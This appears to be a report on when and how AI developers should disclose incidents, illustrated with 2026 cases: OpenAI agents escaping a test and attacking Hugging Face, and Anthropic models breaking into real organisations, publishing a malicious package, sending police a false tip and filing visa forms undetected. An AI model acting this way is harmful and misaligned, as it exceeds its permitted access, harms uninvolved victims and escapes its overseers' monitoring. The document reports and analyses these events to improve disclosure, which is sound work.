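| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Yes |
| Annenberg | AI's effect on the US will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) | No, interviews ended on 19 July |
| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | No |
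| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | Unclear |
| Rutgers | Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) | Yes, but so were many other events |

Quinnipiac's is the only comparison that spans the disclosure over a reasonably short period, and it shows no sign of a backlash. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the true change in pessimism was probably between a fall of about seven points and a rise of about three, so a small rise is possible but a large one is unlikely.

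The question may also have been the wrong one, since someone could be alarmed by agents that break into other companies and still not expect AI to make their own daily life worse. Much else happened between March and September besides the Hugging Face break-in, including Anthropic's disclosures and the discovery of OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. If those events pushed opinion in one direction and useful new products pushed it in the other, the overall result might not have changed.

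Both survey waves in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) preceded OpenAI's statement, the second ending two days before it. In four months, the share of people who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, with no AI incident of comparable prominence to explain it. Comparing two dates can therefore mislead, because if the second wave had taken place a month later, somebody would surely have blamed OpenAI for that rise.

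Annenberg could still produce the most useful evidence. It interviewed 1,241 people in both waves of its survey, and a third round with the same questions would show whether they changed their minds after July. Similarly, researchers happened to survey people in Tokyo just before the TEPCO scandal, which gave them a baseline for comparison.

The other polls are even harder to connect with the incident. Pew Research Center (2026) finished its interviews on 28 June, before the disclosure. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the big increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52%. The share has hardly changed since. Gallup's eight-point rise compares whole years, so it can't be divided into before and after July. The increase in anger in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence,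 but They Don’t Want It in Charge* is striking, but it took place over almost two years. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) was ideally timed, with interviews from 29 July to 10 August, but it is about how people follow information on public issues and has no matching measurement of attitudes to AI from before the disclosure.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, three-quarters of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. These answers look like a backlash, but the questions were new, so there are no earlier results to show whether July made any difference. People were also more worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33%), even after a summer of stories about misbehaving agents.

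The effects of OpenAI's disclosure are much easier to find among lawmakers and security specialists than among the public. Most Americans were already wary of AI, and another alarming story may have confirmed their view.

### A misled regulator and an alarming technology

The regulators' anger at Cruise was mostly about how the company had treated them. If Cruise had told every official about the dragging on the first morning, there would have been no false report or criminal case, and the suspension would have had only one of its two grounds. Cruise had developed a software fix for the car's mistake by November.

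If OpenAI had published a full report on 21 July, it would have avoided five weeks of demands for detail. But its agents would still have escaped from a test environment, worked together without permission and attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test. Those actions were the alarming part, and better communication couldn't have changed them. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the world.

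The disclosure may even have increased the alarm. Until 21 July, the public knew only that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it was natural to assume that a criminal had sent them. OpenAI's statement revealed that the agents were its own and had acted without anyone telling them to. This resembles the case in the earlier worked example in which an honest disclosure badly hurts the rest of the industry. But the statement also prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

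The different outcomes for the two companies don't show that OpenAI's candour protected it. Cruise needed a permit to put its cars on the road, and an angry regulator could take that away in a day. OpenAI needed no permit to run its tests, so no regulator had the same power over it. Cruise's customers could also switch to Waymo, while several of OpenAI's main rivals turned out to have had similar incidents. A much fairer comparison with Cruise would be a frontier developer that misled a regulator with the power to stop its work, but no such case has occurred so far.

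## When to disclose, and to whom first

A developer disclosing an AI incident has several audiences who need different things at different times. The owner of a hacked server needs a warning at once, even a very incomplete one. The public can usually wait a little longer, but people also want to know why the failure happened, and that can take weeks to find out. A sensible order is to preserve the records, warn anyone the incident could still harm, tell the regulator, tell the public what the developer knows and doesn't know, set a date for the next update, and publish the full account when it is ready.

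Anthropic's 2026 disclosures are a good test of this order because the company dated most of its steps and later admitted that it had been too confident in one of its early explanations. The table shows how it handled the break-ins its models carried out during cybersecurity tests.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Began reviewing old test transcripts, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped its cybersecurity tests |
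| 24 July | Identified three break-ins, the earliest from April |
| 27 July | Tried to contact the three organisations and reached two |
| 30 July | Told the public |
| 31 August | Published an update on its security changes |
| 9 September | Disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, and changed its explanation of the cause |

### Preserving the records

A company has to preserve its records before it understands the incident, because nobody can tell yet which ones will matter. Many systems delete old logs automatically, and engineers rushing to fix a fault can overwrite the evidence. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained the January break-in, and the company could correct its count later only because it still had them.

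Transcripts alone aren't enough, because they show only what a model wrote and which commands it ran. Network logs show which outside computers the test machine contacted, including contacts nobody was looking for. Greg Casar, who had led a group of members of Congress in questioning Anthropic in August, wrote again on 2 September to ask about both. Casar (2026) asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed odd activity before 23 July, such as unexpected outgoing traffic, whether they had kept network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them.

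Anthropic had said in July that neither company knew about the open internet connection until the review. That doesn't fully answer Casar, because somebody could have seen strange traffic without realising what it meant, as OpenAI's staff did with their agents' messages in May. The answer affects who is to blame and for what. If someone recognised a break-in before July, the detection lag was shorter than it appeared, the disclosure lag was longer, and some of the apparent failure to detect was concealment.

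Developers should almost always preserve records immediately, but they have reason to limit who can see them. Anthropic's transcripts came from runs in which its models had taken real companies' credentials and reached a real database. Every extra copy of such material increases the risk of theft, so a developer should keep the originals, restrict access to a small team and agree with the victims on when to delete their data.

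### Warning people who can still be harmed

Anthropic identified the three break-ins on a Friday and contacted the victims the following Monday. Its models had stolen credentials, and an earlier warning would have let the victims change them sooner. The credentials had already been exposed for weeks or months, so the weekend probably added little risk, but nobody could have been sure of that at the time.

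A developer needs much less information to warn the victim than to make a public statement. The victim needs to know which systems the model entered, when, what it took and whom to call, and the developer can tell them this without knowing why the model did it. The best argument for waiting is that the developer has to find the right organisation and convince it that the warning is real. A transcript may show only an internet address, and a stranger's message saying that an AI has broken into your database looks a lot like a scam.

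It can also be hard to decide who counts as a victim. In one of the July cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to go further into the company's systems. Anthropic described notifying the company and PyPI's staff, but didn't mention the owners of the other 14 systems. Some of these were probably automated malware scanners whose owners needed no warning, though that is hard to know without asking them.

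Victims often have information that the developer lacks. When Anthropic's staff found the false murder tip in September, they presumably couldn't tell that the Philadelphia police website had marked it as spam. For all they knew, a detective had spent the summer looking for the witness. Anthropic could say that the incident had little real-world impact only after somebody had asked the police. A developer that delays a warning because the harm seems small may be relying on a guess.

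### Telling the regulator

Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on October 7, the State Department on the 8th, and the White House and the public on the 9th, roughly the order that the federal agencies recommended a week later. Unlike telling victims, telling a regulator early can reveal a fault shared by several developers, because the regulator may hear from more than one of them. Four developers had the same problem with the same testing firm in 2026, and one office receiving all four reports could have spotted the pattern and warned anyone else who used similar tests.

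Reporting early is risky because the first facts are often wrong and a report to a regulator becomes an official record. A developer can reduce that risk by sending a short report that separates established facts from guesses and promises corrections. A regulator can more easily forgive a wrong guess if the company labelled it as a guess. Cruise's false report led to a criminal fine because it left out something its staff knew, which a developer can avoid by including what it knows in the short report.

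When Anthropic told the government, there was no standard for judging whether it had done so quickly enough. The White House's task force on advanced AI responded on 9 October that companies must disclose incidents "immediately", that this was "not optional", and that it would not tolerate delays. But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the task force hadn't explained the penalties or how it would enforce the requirement. The task force's statement also didn't define "immediately", so a developer couldn't tell whether the eleven days between finding the Philadelphia tip and telling the White House would count as immediate.

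### Telling the public before the cause is clear

Disclosing quickly helps other companies as well as the public. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, and Casar pointed out that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. If OpenAI had waited six weeks to publish a polished report, Anthropic's victims would probably have remained unaware about six weeks longer.

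But waiting improves the explanation. Anthropic published a week after starting its review, and much of what it said about the causes of the break-ins changed within six weeks.

| Subject | Anthropic on 30 July | Anthropic on 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Number of break-ins | Three | Four |
| Cause | Closer to an operational failure than to a misaligned model | An operational failure plus two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness |
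| Why the models attacked real systems | They believed the systems were part of a simulation | Their reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it |
| The model that stopped by itself | One reason for "cautious optimism" | Possibly luck, because it usually carried on when rerun |
| The attack by Claude Opus 4.7 | It took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a database | It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |

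The July explanation relied heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. Anthropic later tested it by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, after editing the evidence the model saw. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed pieces of evidence from the incident, without the earlier context, to separate copies of the model. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that a system was real.

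Anthropic wrote in September that "we should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed, and explained that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. Experiments to test such claims take weeks, but the company didn't need to offer a cause in order to disclose quickly. It could have reported that the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and that nobody had yet tested whether this was why they acted as they did.

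The July post did say that it reflected current understanding, and it warned against drawing conclusions from three cases. But it also compared the incidents favourably with OpenAI's, partly on the grounds that they were closer to an operational failure. A company that makes such a comparison after a week's work will look worse if its explanation later changes.

The early announcement was still worth making. Two of the organisations learned of break-ins they hadn't noticed, other developers had a reason to check their own records, and most of the basic facts proved correct. The changed explanation is a reason to publish the events first and the cause later, but only a weak reason to delay the whole announcement.

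### Setting a date and publishing the full account

On 31 August, Anthropic promised to share more "in the coming weeks". Two days later, Casar asked for a report as thorough as OpenAI's and added, "By what date?" Anthropic published its assessment a week after that, so it may have had a date it could have announced.

A company that sets a date for publishing its findings risks missing it, and people may then suspect that it has found something worse. It may also be tempted to publish before the findings are ready. It can reduce both risks by promising only an update on a set day, even if the update is just that the investigation continues.

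An update should also say what the company is still looking for. Sometime in August, Anthropic's staff found the batch of transcripts that their first search had missed. The 31 August update still mentioned only three break-ins in Irregular's tests. It isn't clear whether staff had confirmed the fourth by then, but if they were still checking, saying that the count might rise would have prepared readers for the news in September. Casar's letter, written the same week as the update, complained that Anthropic hadn't answered whether the three incidents were the only ones.

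The full account should wait longest, so that outsiders can check it. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, the outside evaluator, for an eight-week independent investigation that the two can extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic published its own assessment without waiting for METR's, and before studying the January break-in as closely as the other three. This seems a reasonable compromise, since other developers were running similar tests and could use the findings immediately.

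Even a careful, full account can give the wrong impression. In the wider search for its September report, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan and found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". A month later it disclosed the false police tip and the visa forms, which it considered much less severe. The September statement was still accurate, but a hurried reader could easily have taken it to mean that Anthropic had nothing more to disclose.

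### Counting the days in Philadelphia

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that it left the name and contact fields blank, so the police had no way to reply.

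Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip but only nine days after its staff found it. The police counted from the tip and complained of a "two-month delay", although 81 days is closer to three months. Counting from the tip was natural for them because a false statement had been in their records all that time, and it made no difference to them how much of the wait was due to poor monitoring and how much to slow communication.

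A developer has reasons to measure its delay from the date of discovery, because it can't report what it doesn't know and most legal deadlines start then. Anthropic doesn't seem to have publicly defended the nine-day figure, although it gave the police the date needed to calculate it. Citing that figure alone would have looked like an excuse for the 72 days in which it noticed nothing.

The nine-day delay also needs an explanation. In July, Anthropic took three days to contact the victims of much more complicated incidents. In the Philadelphia case it knew from the start whom to call, though it was also dealing with several other government websites and may have wanted to contact all the agencies together. On 29 September, the day after the discovery, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met other AI leaders at the White House, where they signed an agreement to police themselves. There is no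 evidence that Amodei knew about the tip by then, but a coincidence like this makes even a short unexplained delay look suspicious.

To head off such a dispute, a company should publish the dates of the event, the discovery, the notice to those affected and the public statement. It should calculate the delays itself and give the longest first, since critics will use that one anyway. It should then explain the detection lag and the disclosure lag separately and say what it will do about each. In this case Anthropic shut down the process that had sent the tip and added a new check for future tests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). It also turned off internet access for Claude in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

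The visa forms show why the detection lag can matter more than the disclosure lag. Anthropic's model filed one application on the State Department's live website in May and 19 more in August. Curi and colleagues report that the company discovered the incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October, so the disclosure lag was at most a few weeks. But the first application had gone unnoticed for around four months or more. If a monitor had caught it in May, Anthropic might have prevented the other 19, which faster reporting after the September discovery could not have done.

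Anthropic also lost some control over who broke the news. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) carried the police department's statement on the afternoon of 9 October, before Anthropic had published its own report. Anthropic's report named none of the organisations, and a State Department official gave Axios the number of visa forms. Some readers therefore first heard about the incidents from an angry victim. Anthropic had told the police two days earlier and could have used that time to agree on when both would publish.

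### When a delay is justified

A developer can have good reasons to withhold details of an incident, such as a name or a method, but those reasons rarely justify concealing that the incident happened.

An unpatched flaw is the clearest reason to delay publishing details. The models in the July incidents got in through weak passwords and other basic weaknesses, so naming the organisations before they had fixed these would have shown criminals where to look. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In 2025 it also began announcing which product was affected within about a week of reporting a flaw to the maker. This lets users know that a fix is coming without showing attackers how to exploit the flaw.

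Some flaws can't be fixed in 90 days. Suppose an unreleased model found a mathematical weakness in some of the encryption that protects the internet. This wouldn't be an AI incident if the model caused no harm and stayed within its limits, but its developer would still have to decide when to disclose the weakness. The developer could tell governments first, then announce the weakness publicly without publishing the method.

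Keeping the method secret would be easy to defend, because replacing encryption across the internet takes years and a published method would help attackers immediately. But saying nothing at all would give other companies less reason to replace their encryption quickly.

Such a vague announcement would leave people guessing which systems were at risk, so the developer should name any widely used system it knows is safe, unless that would give attackers a clue. Telling a government first is also risky, because intelligence agencies have their own uses for broken encryption.

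Outsiders normally can't check a claim when the evidence is secret. A developer that withholds technical evidence about a flaw or an incident could ask an independent body to examine the evidence and publish a conclusion.

A police inquiry can also justify a delay, for example if an announcement would warn a suspect who hijacked a model. Investigators should request the delay in writing and give an end date, since a company could otherwise use an inquiry as an excuse to stay silent indefinitely. An inquiry doesn't always require silence. Hugging Face called in the police after the July break-in and still published an account within days.

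When a disclosure could identify a victim, leaving out the identifying details is usually better than delaying it. When Anthropic quoted the false tip, it removed the name of the street, and the police didn't say which murder the tip concerned. This made the victim's family less likely to find the case in the news, while the public still learned what the model had done. If an incident can't be described without identifying the victim, a short delay gives that person or organisation time to prepare.

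None of these reasons seems to apply to a breach that OpenAI kept quiet in 2023. Early that year, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and stole details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff and board in April. The public learned of the breach in July 2024 from the New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*. According to the newspaper, executives decided not to announce the breach because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they didn't tell the FBI.

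This was a theft from an AI company, not an AI incident, and OpenAI reasonably argued that no customer needed to change a password. But its executives judged the threat to national security themselves instead of asking the people whose job that is. A confidential report to the FBI would have let OpenAI check its theory about the hacker without revealing anything to the public. OpenAI also told its whole staff, so hundreds of people knew and a journalist was likely to hear of it eventually. The company then stayed silent publicly for about 15 months, and there is no clear sign that it lost many customers because of the exposure, so in that narrow sense the silence may have worked.

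### How timing goes wrong

A first statement can be more confident than the investigation later supports, as Anthropic's was in July. A safety report the company published in February had a similar problem. It rated the risk from Anthropic's models as very low without considering the platforms where contractors chat with models to help train them, on which filters against biological weapons were off. Anthropic later raised the rating to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Early signs of this mistake include a main conclusion based on a single kind of evidence, such as a model's own account of its beliefs, and a word like "all" or "only" in a statement based on a search of some of the records.

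Facts can also come out in pieces, so that each announcement makes the previous one look evasive. A company can't always avoid this, because it learns more over time. This becomes a problem when outsiders supply the missing facts, or when the company turns out to have known them already. An early sign is that someone outside the company, such as a victim or a testing partner, knows an important fact that isn't in the draft announcement. Errors spread in the same way. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to clarify that, by Anthropic's account, the models had not "escaped" from their test environment. If reporters need the same correction more than once, the company's description is probably unclear.

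A victim may learn of the incident from the news. When Anthropic went public on 30 July, it still hadn't reached one of the three organisations its models had hacked, Chan (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Because Anthropic named none of them, that organisation could have read the story without recognising itself. Naming it would have warned it, but would also have shown everyone else that its security was weak.

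If an organisation on the contact list hasn't replied by the day before publication, the developer can try its web host or a national cybersecurity agency, which may have a working phone number. If there is still no answer after a few days, the developer should generally publish anyway without naming the organisation, because one unanswered message shouldn't keep everyone else uninformed.

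## What to say about the failure

A company that announces an incident also has to explain whose fault it was. The best-known guide to this is situational crisis communication theory, which the communication researcher W. Timothy Coombs developed from the 1990s onwards. Coombs argues that people think worse of an organisation the more responsible they hold it for a crisis, and that the organisation protects its reputation best by accepting about as much blame as they already assign to it. He expects the organisation to tell people how to protect themselves before it tries to protect its reputation.

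### How much blame to accept

Coombs divides crises into three groups according to how much responsibility people usually assign. The AI examples in the table are illustrations, not his.

| Group | Typical crises | AI examples | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim (little blame) | False rumours, sabotage, natural disasters | Someone fakes a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, or an attacker hijacks an agent | Deny what is false, and otherwise inform and sympathise |
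| Accidental (some blame) | Technical faults | A model does something that careful testing gave no reason to expect | Explain what the company didn't intend or couldn't control |
| Preventable (heavy blame) | Human error, misconduct | Staff leave a test connected to the internet, ignore a warning or file a false report | Apologise and compensate |

In his 2007 rules, reproduced in *Situational crisis communication theory*, Coombs recommends apologies and compensation for any preventable crisis, however good the organisation's record. He also warns that combining denial with playing down the crisis or making amends weakens the whole response. An organisation that has had similar crises before should treat even an accident as preventable, because people will see it that way. By September 2026 this applied to Anthropic, whose fourth break-in was reported under the headline *Anthropic Reveals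 Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026).

An incident can also change groups as people learn more. When OpenAI announced in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a reader could have taken it for an accident. That became much harder in September, when the press reported that employees had warned executives months earlier. A developer choosing its response on the first day should consider which group the incident will belong to once its internal communications are public.

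The theory's advice has weaker support than its account of blame. Ma and Zhan (2016) pooled the research on both in *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation*. People who held an organisation more responsible thought worse of it, but choosing the recommended response protected its reputation only a little. Coombs replied in *Reflections on a meta-analysis* that every theory has limits and that the results help to identify when other advice would work better. The findings suggest that wording can't protect a developer's reputation when people blame it for the failure, though research on apologies and denials shows that wording can still make things a good deal worse.

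### What happens when a denial turns out to be false

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) tested whether people forgive a competence failure and an integrity failure in the same way. 200 students watched a videotaped interview with an accountant applying for a job. The recruiter had heard that she had once understated a client's income on a tax return. In some versions the allegation was that she hadn't known the tax rules, and in others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

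Students in this experiment rated the integrity of an accused woman without learning whether the accusation was true. When it concerned her knowledge, they gave her 5.32 out of 7 if she apologised and 4.27 if she denied it. When it concerned her honesty, they gave her 2.73 after an apology and 4.39 after a denial. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that people infer little about someone's ability from one error, because everyone makes mistakes, but assume that only a dishonest person cheats. They therefore take an apology for cheating as confirmation that the person is dishonest.

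A second experiment, with 444 students, added a ruling from the state accountancy board that she was guilty or innocent. The table shows the average ratings, out of 7, of her integrity and of how likely students were to hire her.

| Accusation | Ruling | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Hiring after apology | Hiring after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules | Guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
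| Cheated on purpose | Guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Didn't know the rules | Innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Cheated on purpose | Innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

Denial worked best for an accountant whom the board cleared of cheating. A developer can learn most from comparing the two guilty rulings. An accountant who admitted that she hadn't known the rules scored 4.60 for integrity. If she denied it and the board found her guilty, she scored 2.62, almost exactly the same as one who admitted cheating on purpose.

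Exposed concealment can turn an AI company's competence failure into an integrity failure. Forgetting to disconnect a test from the internet is a competence failure, for which an apology works fairly well. An apology is much less effective if the developer denies the incident and somebody proves it happened, because the failure is then one of integrity. In WashU's *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, researcher Kurt Dirks says that people give a dishonest act more weight than any later repentance. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi cite research that found a similar pattern for organisations, which lose more trust over integrity failures and regain less of it by apologising.

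In the experiment, an accountant who had cheated was also rated no lower on integrity for lying about it (2.72) than for confessing (2.63). Kim and colleagues warn that people punish such liars little more than those who confess, which gives a guilty party a reason to lie. But students were much less willing to hire the liar (2.82, compared with 4.07). Willingness to hire is probably the measure closest to a customer's decision to keep buying, and the lie affected it far more than the original offence did.

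These results come from students judging one stranger, about 55 per version. No version had her stay silent, or apologise after the board exposed her denial. People may judge a company less harshly for saying nothing than for lying, so the drop from 4.60 to 2.62 is better evidence about false statements than about silence.

### The model, the test, the contractor or the company

AI incidents usually have several causes, and a developer can choose which to put first. In its statement of 30 July about the three break-ins, Anthropic named four. It had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, the machines were in fact connected. It said both companies could have checked the connections, watched the tests as they ran and read the records more carefully. It also criticised one model, Mythos 5, for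 going to such lengths to publish a malicious software package.

This was a fairly complete list, and Anthropic thanked Irregular instead of attacking it. But the order and wording shifted some of the blame. The first sentence placed the models in "a third-party evaluation environment", and only near the end did Anthropic address its own responsibility, promising to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". By saying "as if", Anthropic accepted the work of repair without quite accepting the fault. The statement didn't include an apology.

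Most people learn about an incident from a short news story that has room for only one cause. Axios described the cause as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) reported that Anthropic had attributed the incidents to the test environment, while outside specialists saw a broader need for better controls. The *Washington Examiner* presented the model as the cause in *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* (Zimmermann, 2026), although Anthropic had written that no model deliberately tried to escape. A company can't choose the headline, but it can put the cause it considers most important in the first sentence of its statement.

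The research on spillover suggests that blaming the model can move some of the damage from the company to its rivals. But the model is the developer's product, so customers who hear that it acted recklessly will want to know whether they are using the same one. The explanation may also need correcting later, as Anthropic's did.

Blaming the test set-up, by contrast, makes the product look sound and the problem easy to fix, since engineers can close an internet connection in an afternoon. Anthropic made part of this argument explicitly when it wrote that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. That may well be true, but a company would want it to be true, so readers have reason to want independent evidence.

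Blaming a contractor is the riskiest choice. Crisis researchers class scapegoating as a form of denial, as shown in a table reprinted in O'Dwyer's *An Integrated Strategy Toolkit for Organizational Crisis Communication Strategies (CCS)*. By Coombs's rules, it would undermine any apology in the same statement. The developer also chose the contractor and decided how closely to check its work. The developer may still need to name the contractor so that other customers, like the other developers that used Irregular, can look for the same fault.

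As a general rule, it seems best for the company to begin with what it failed to do. This will be accurate in most cases, because the developer writes the instructions and decides how much monitoring to pay for. If the failure was one of skill or care, the accountant experiment suggests that admitting it damages trust far less than a denial that is later proved false. A developer that did something worse has a harder choice, since confessing to dishonesty wins back little trust. It should still not lie, if only because its own logs may contain evidence of what happened.

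### Technical detail and alarming words

A technical detail belongs in a statement if it helps someone protect themselves or check the company's account. After Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package to PyPI, Anthropic gave PyPI's staff the technical traces needed to recognise it. Anthropic also promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the attack within a week, so outsiders could compare the company's description with what the model did. It withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations its models had hacked.

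An earlier report by the company lacked such material. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 targets. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. The Express Tribune noted that Anthropic had published a detailed account of the attack but not the data others would need to confirm it. A long statement can therefore look open even when readers have to take the company's word for its main claims.

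Anthropic wrote in that report that the attackers had used AI's abilities "to an unprecedented degree" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Reveals it Detected and Stymied a Recent Cyber Breach*). Blaze Media then began its headline with the word, in *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*. OpenAI used the same word for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

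Calling an event unprecedented can usefully warn other developers that their existing precautions may not be enough. It also works as an excuse, because nobody can be expected to prepare for something that has never happened, and so it moves the incident from the preventable group towards the accidental one. The claim is also easy to get wrong. When OpenAI made its statement, Anthropic's and Google's models had already got into real organisations' systems, though the public didn't know this yet. OpenAI could still argue that its case was new because its agents had exploited previously unknown flaws, whereas Anthropic's had used an open connection, a contrast that The Record also drew. It would have been safer for OpenAI to make that specific claim. The company can support the statement "We know of no earlier case in which a model did this" if it defines "this".

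Alarming language also makes people suspect that a developer is advertising. A model that can break into companies sounds powerful, and some buyers want a powerful model. *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported a specialist's view that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI were pure hype, and described the company as presenting itself as the only one people could trust. The previous April, after outsiders had reportedly gained access to Mythos without permission, Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck told SiliconANGLE (2026) that Anthropic's marketing had been "effectively a challenge" to intruders. The suspicion matters even if it is false, because in one experiment companies lost the benefit of disclosing their own failures once people knew the message was meant to persuade them.

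The best reply to the claim that frightening people is good publicity is that a reputation for dangerous models can hurt a company. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both models off for all its customers to comply, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). More than 100 security specialists and executives protested that the models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If they were right, the government was restricting Anthropic for a capability that its rivals' models also had. An incident report didn't prompt the order, so this case shows that a frightening reputation can do harm, but not how much harm a disclosure does.

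A company may sincerely report a danger and also enjoy looking formidable. The details of its report offer some help in telling the two motives apart. Anthropic reported in July that its models had relied on weak passwords and other basic techniques, and that one had tried several ways of getting money for a phone number and failed. These details are unflattering enough that they are unlikely to have been included for marketing. A statement deserves more suspicion if it dwells on what the model could do and passes quickly over who failed to stop it.

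### The Cathedral dispute

On 26 October 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that Cathedral, a months-old security start-up whose founders had worked for the US government's former Department of Government Efficiency, had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral's AI agents had found a way in through another company's business software. No Anthropic model had misbehaved, so this wasn't an AI incident at Anthropic, but it shows what a developer faces when an outsider gives the first account and the developer disputes how bad it was.

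The two sides agreed on more than the coverage suggests. The table draws on 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese article based on the *Post*'s reporting, and Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026).

| Question | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How long did it take? | Less than 12 hours to find a way in | Days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software came first |
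| What did the agents reach? | Meeting records, pay and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models | A limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records |
| Who noticed? | Cathedral reported it | Monitoring had already flagged some of the activity, and Anthropic cut off access the same day |
| Did Cathedral behave properly? | It kept its access to data to a minimum | It broke some rules of Anthropic's reward scheme for finding flaws and didn't fully disclose what it had done |
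| What does it mean? | A wake-up call for American companies | Cathedral exaggerated the risk to national security |

Both answers on timing may be accurate, since Cathedral could have spent days on one route and then hours on another. But Cathedral's figure was simpler and came out first. Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026) used it in the headline and mentioned the days of failure further down. Anthropic's phrase "limited set" also did little to help the company. Tangermann wrote that the company "appeared to downplay the severity" of the intrusion.

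Anthropic did better where it was specific. It said that Cathedral hadn't accessed customers' messages to its models, the models' replies, the code of its AI systems or the models themselves. Customers can use that list, and Cathedral could have contradicted it if it had been wrong. Anthropic also said that it had informed federal officials and switched off the faulty software until the supplier fixed it.

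Anthropic's complaints about Cathedral's conduct may have been justified. Cathedral also had a reason to make the findings sound serious, because it sells security tools to the government and to companies. But these complaints don't show whether the systems were secure, and crisis researchers also class attacking the accuser as denial. Anthropic was confirming the intrusion while criticizing the person who found it, which is the kind of mixture Coombs warns against.

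Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's report at the *Post*'s request. According to 凤凰网, he said that Cathedral had found a significant problem, that many companies struggle with outside software, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Anthropic could have said most of this itself. It knew about the intrusion before the *Post*'s story and could have published a short account with the facts it later gave in reply. Readers would then have known what the agents had and hadn't reached before they saw Cathedral's claims.

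### Whether candour invites lawsuits

A company's lawyers may object to much of this advice, because a plaintiff can quote an admission of fault in court. The best evidence on whether candour leads to more lawsuits comes from American hospitals, which have faced the same objection for decades.

In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. When they believed the care had been reasonable, they explained why and defended it. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared the years before and after the programme was fully running.

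| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits and stays, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits and stays, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
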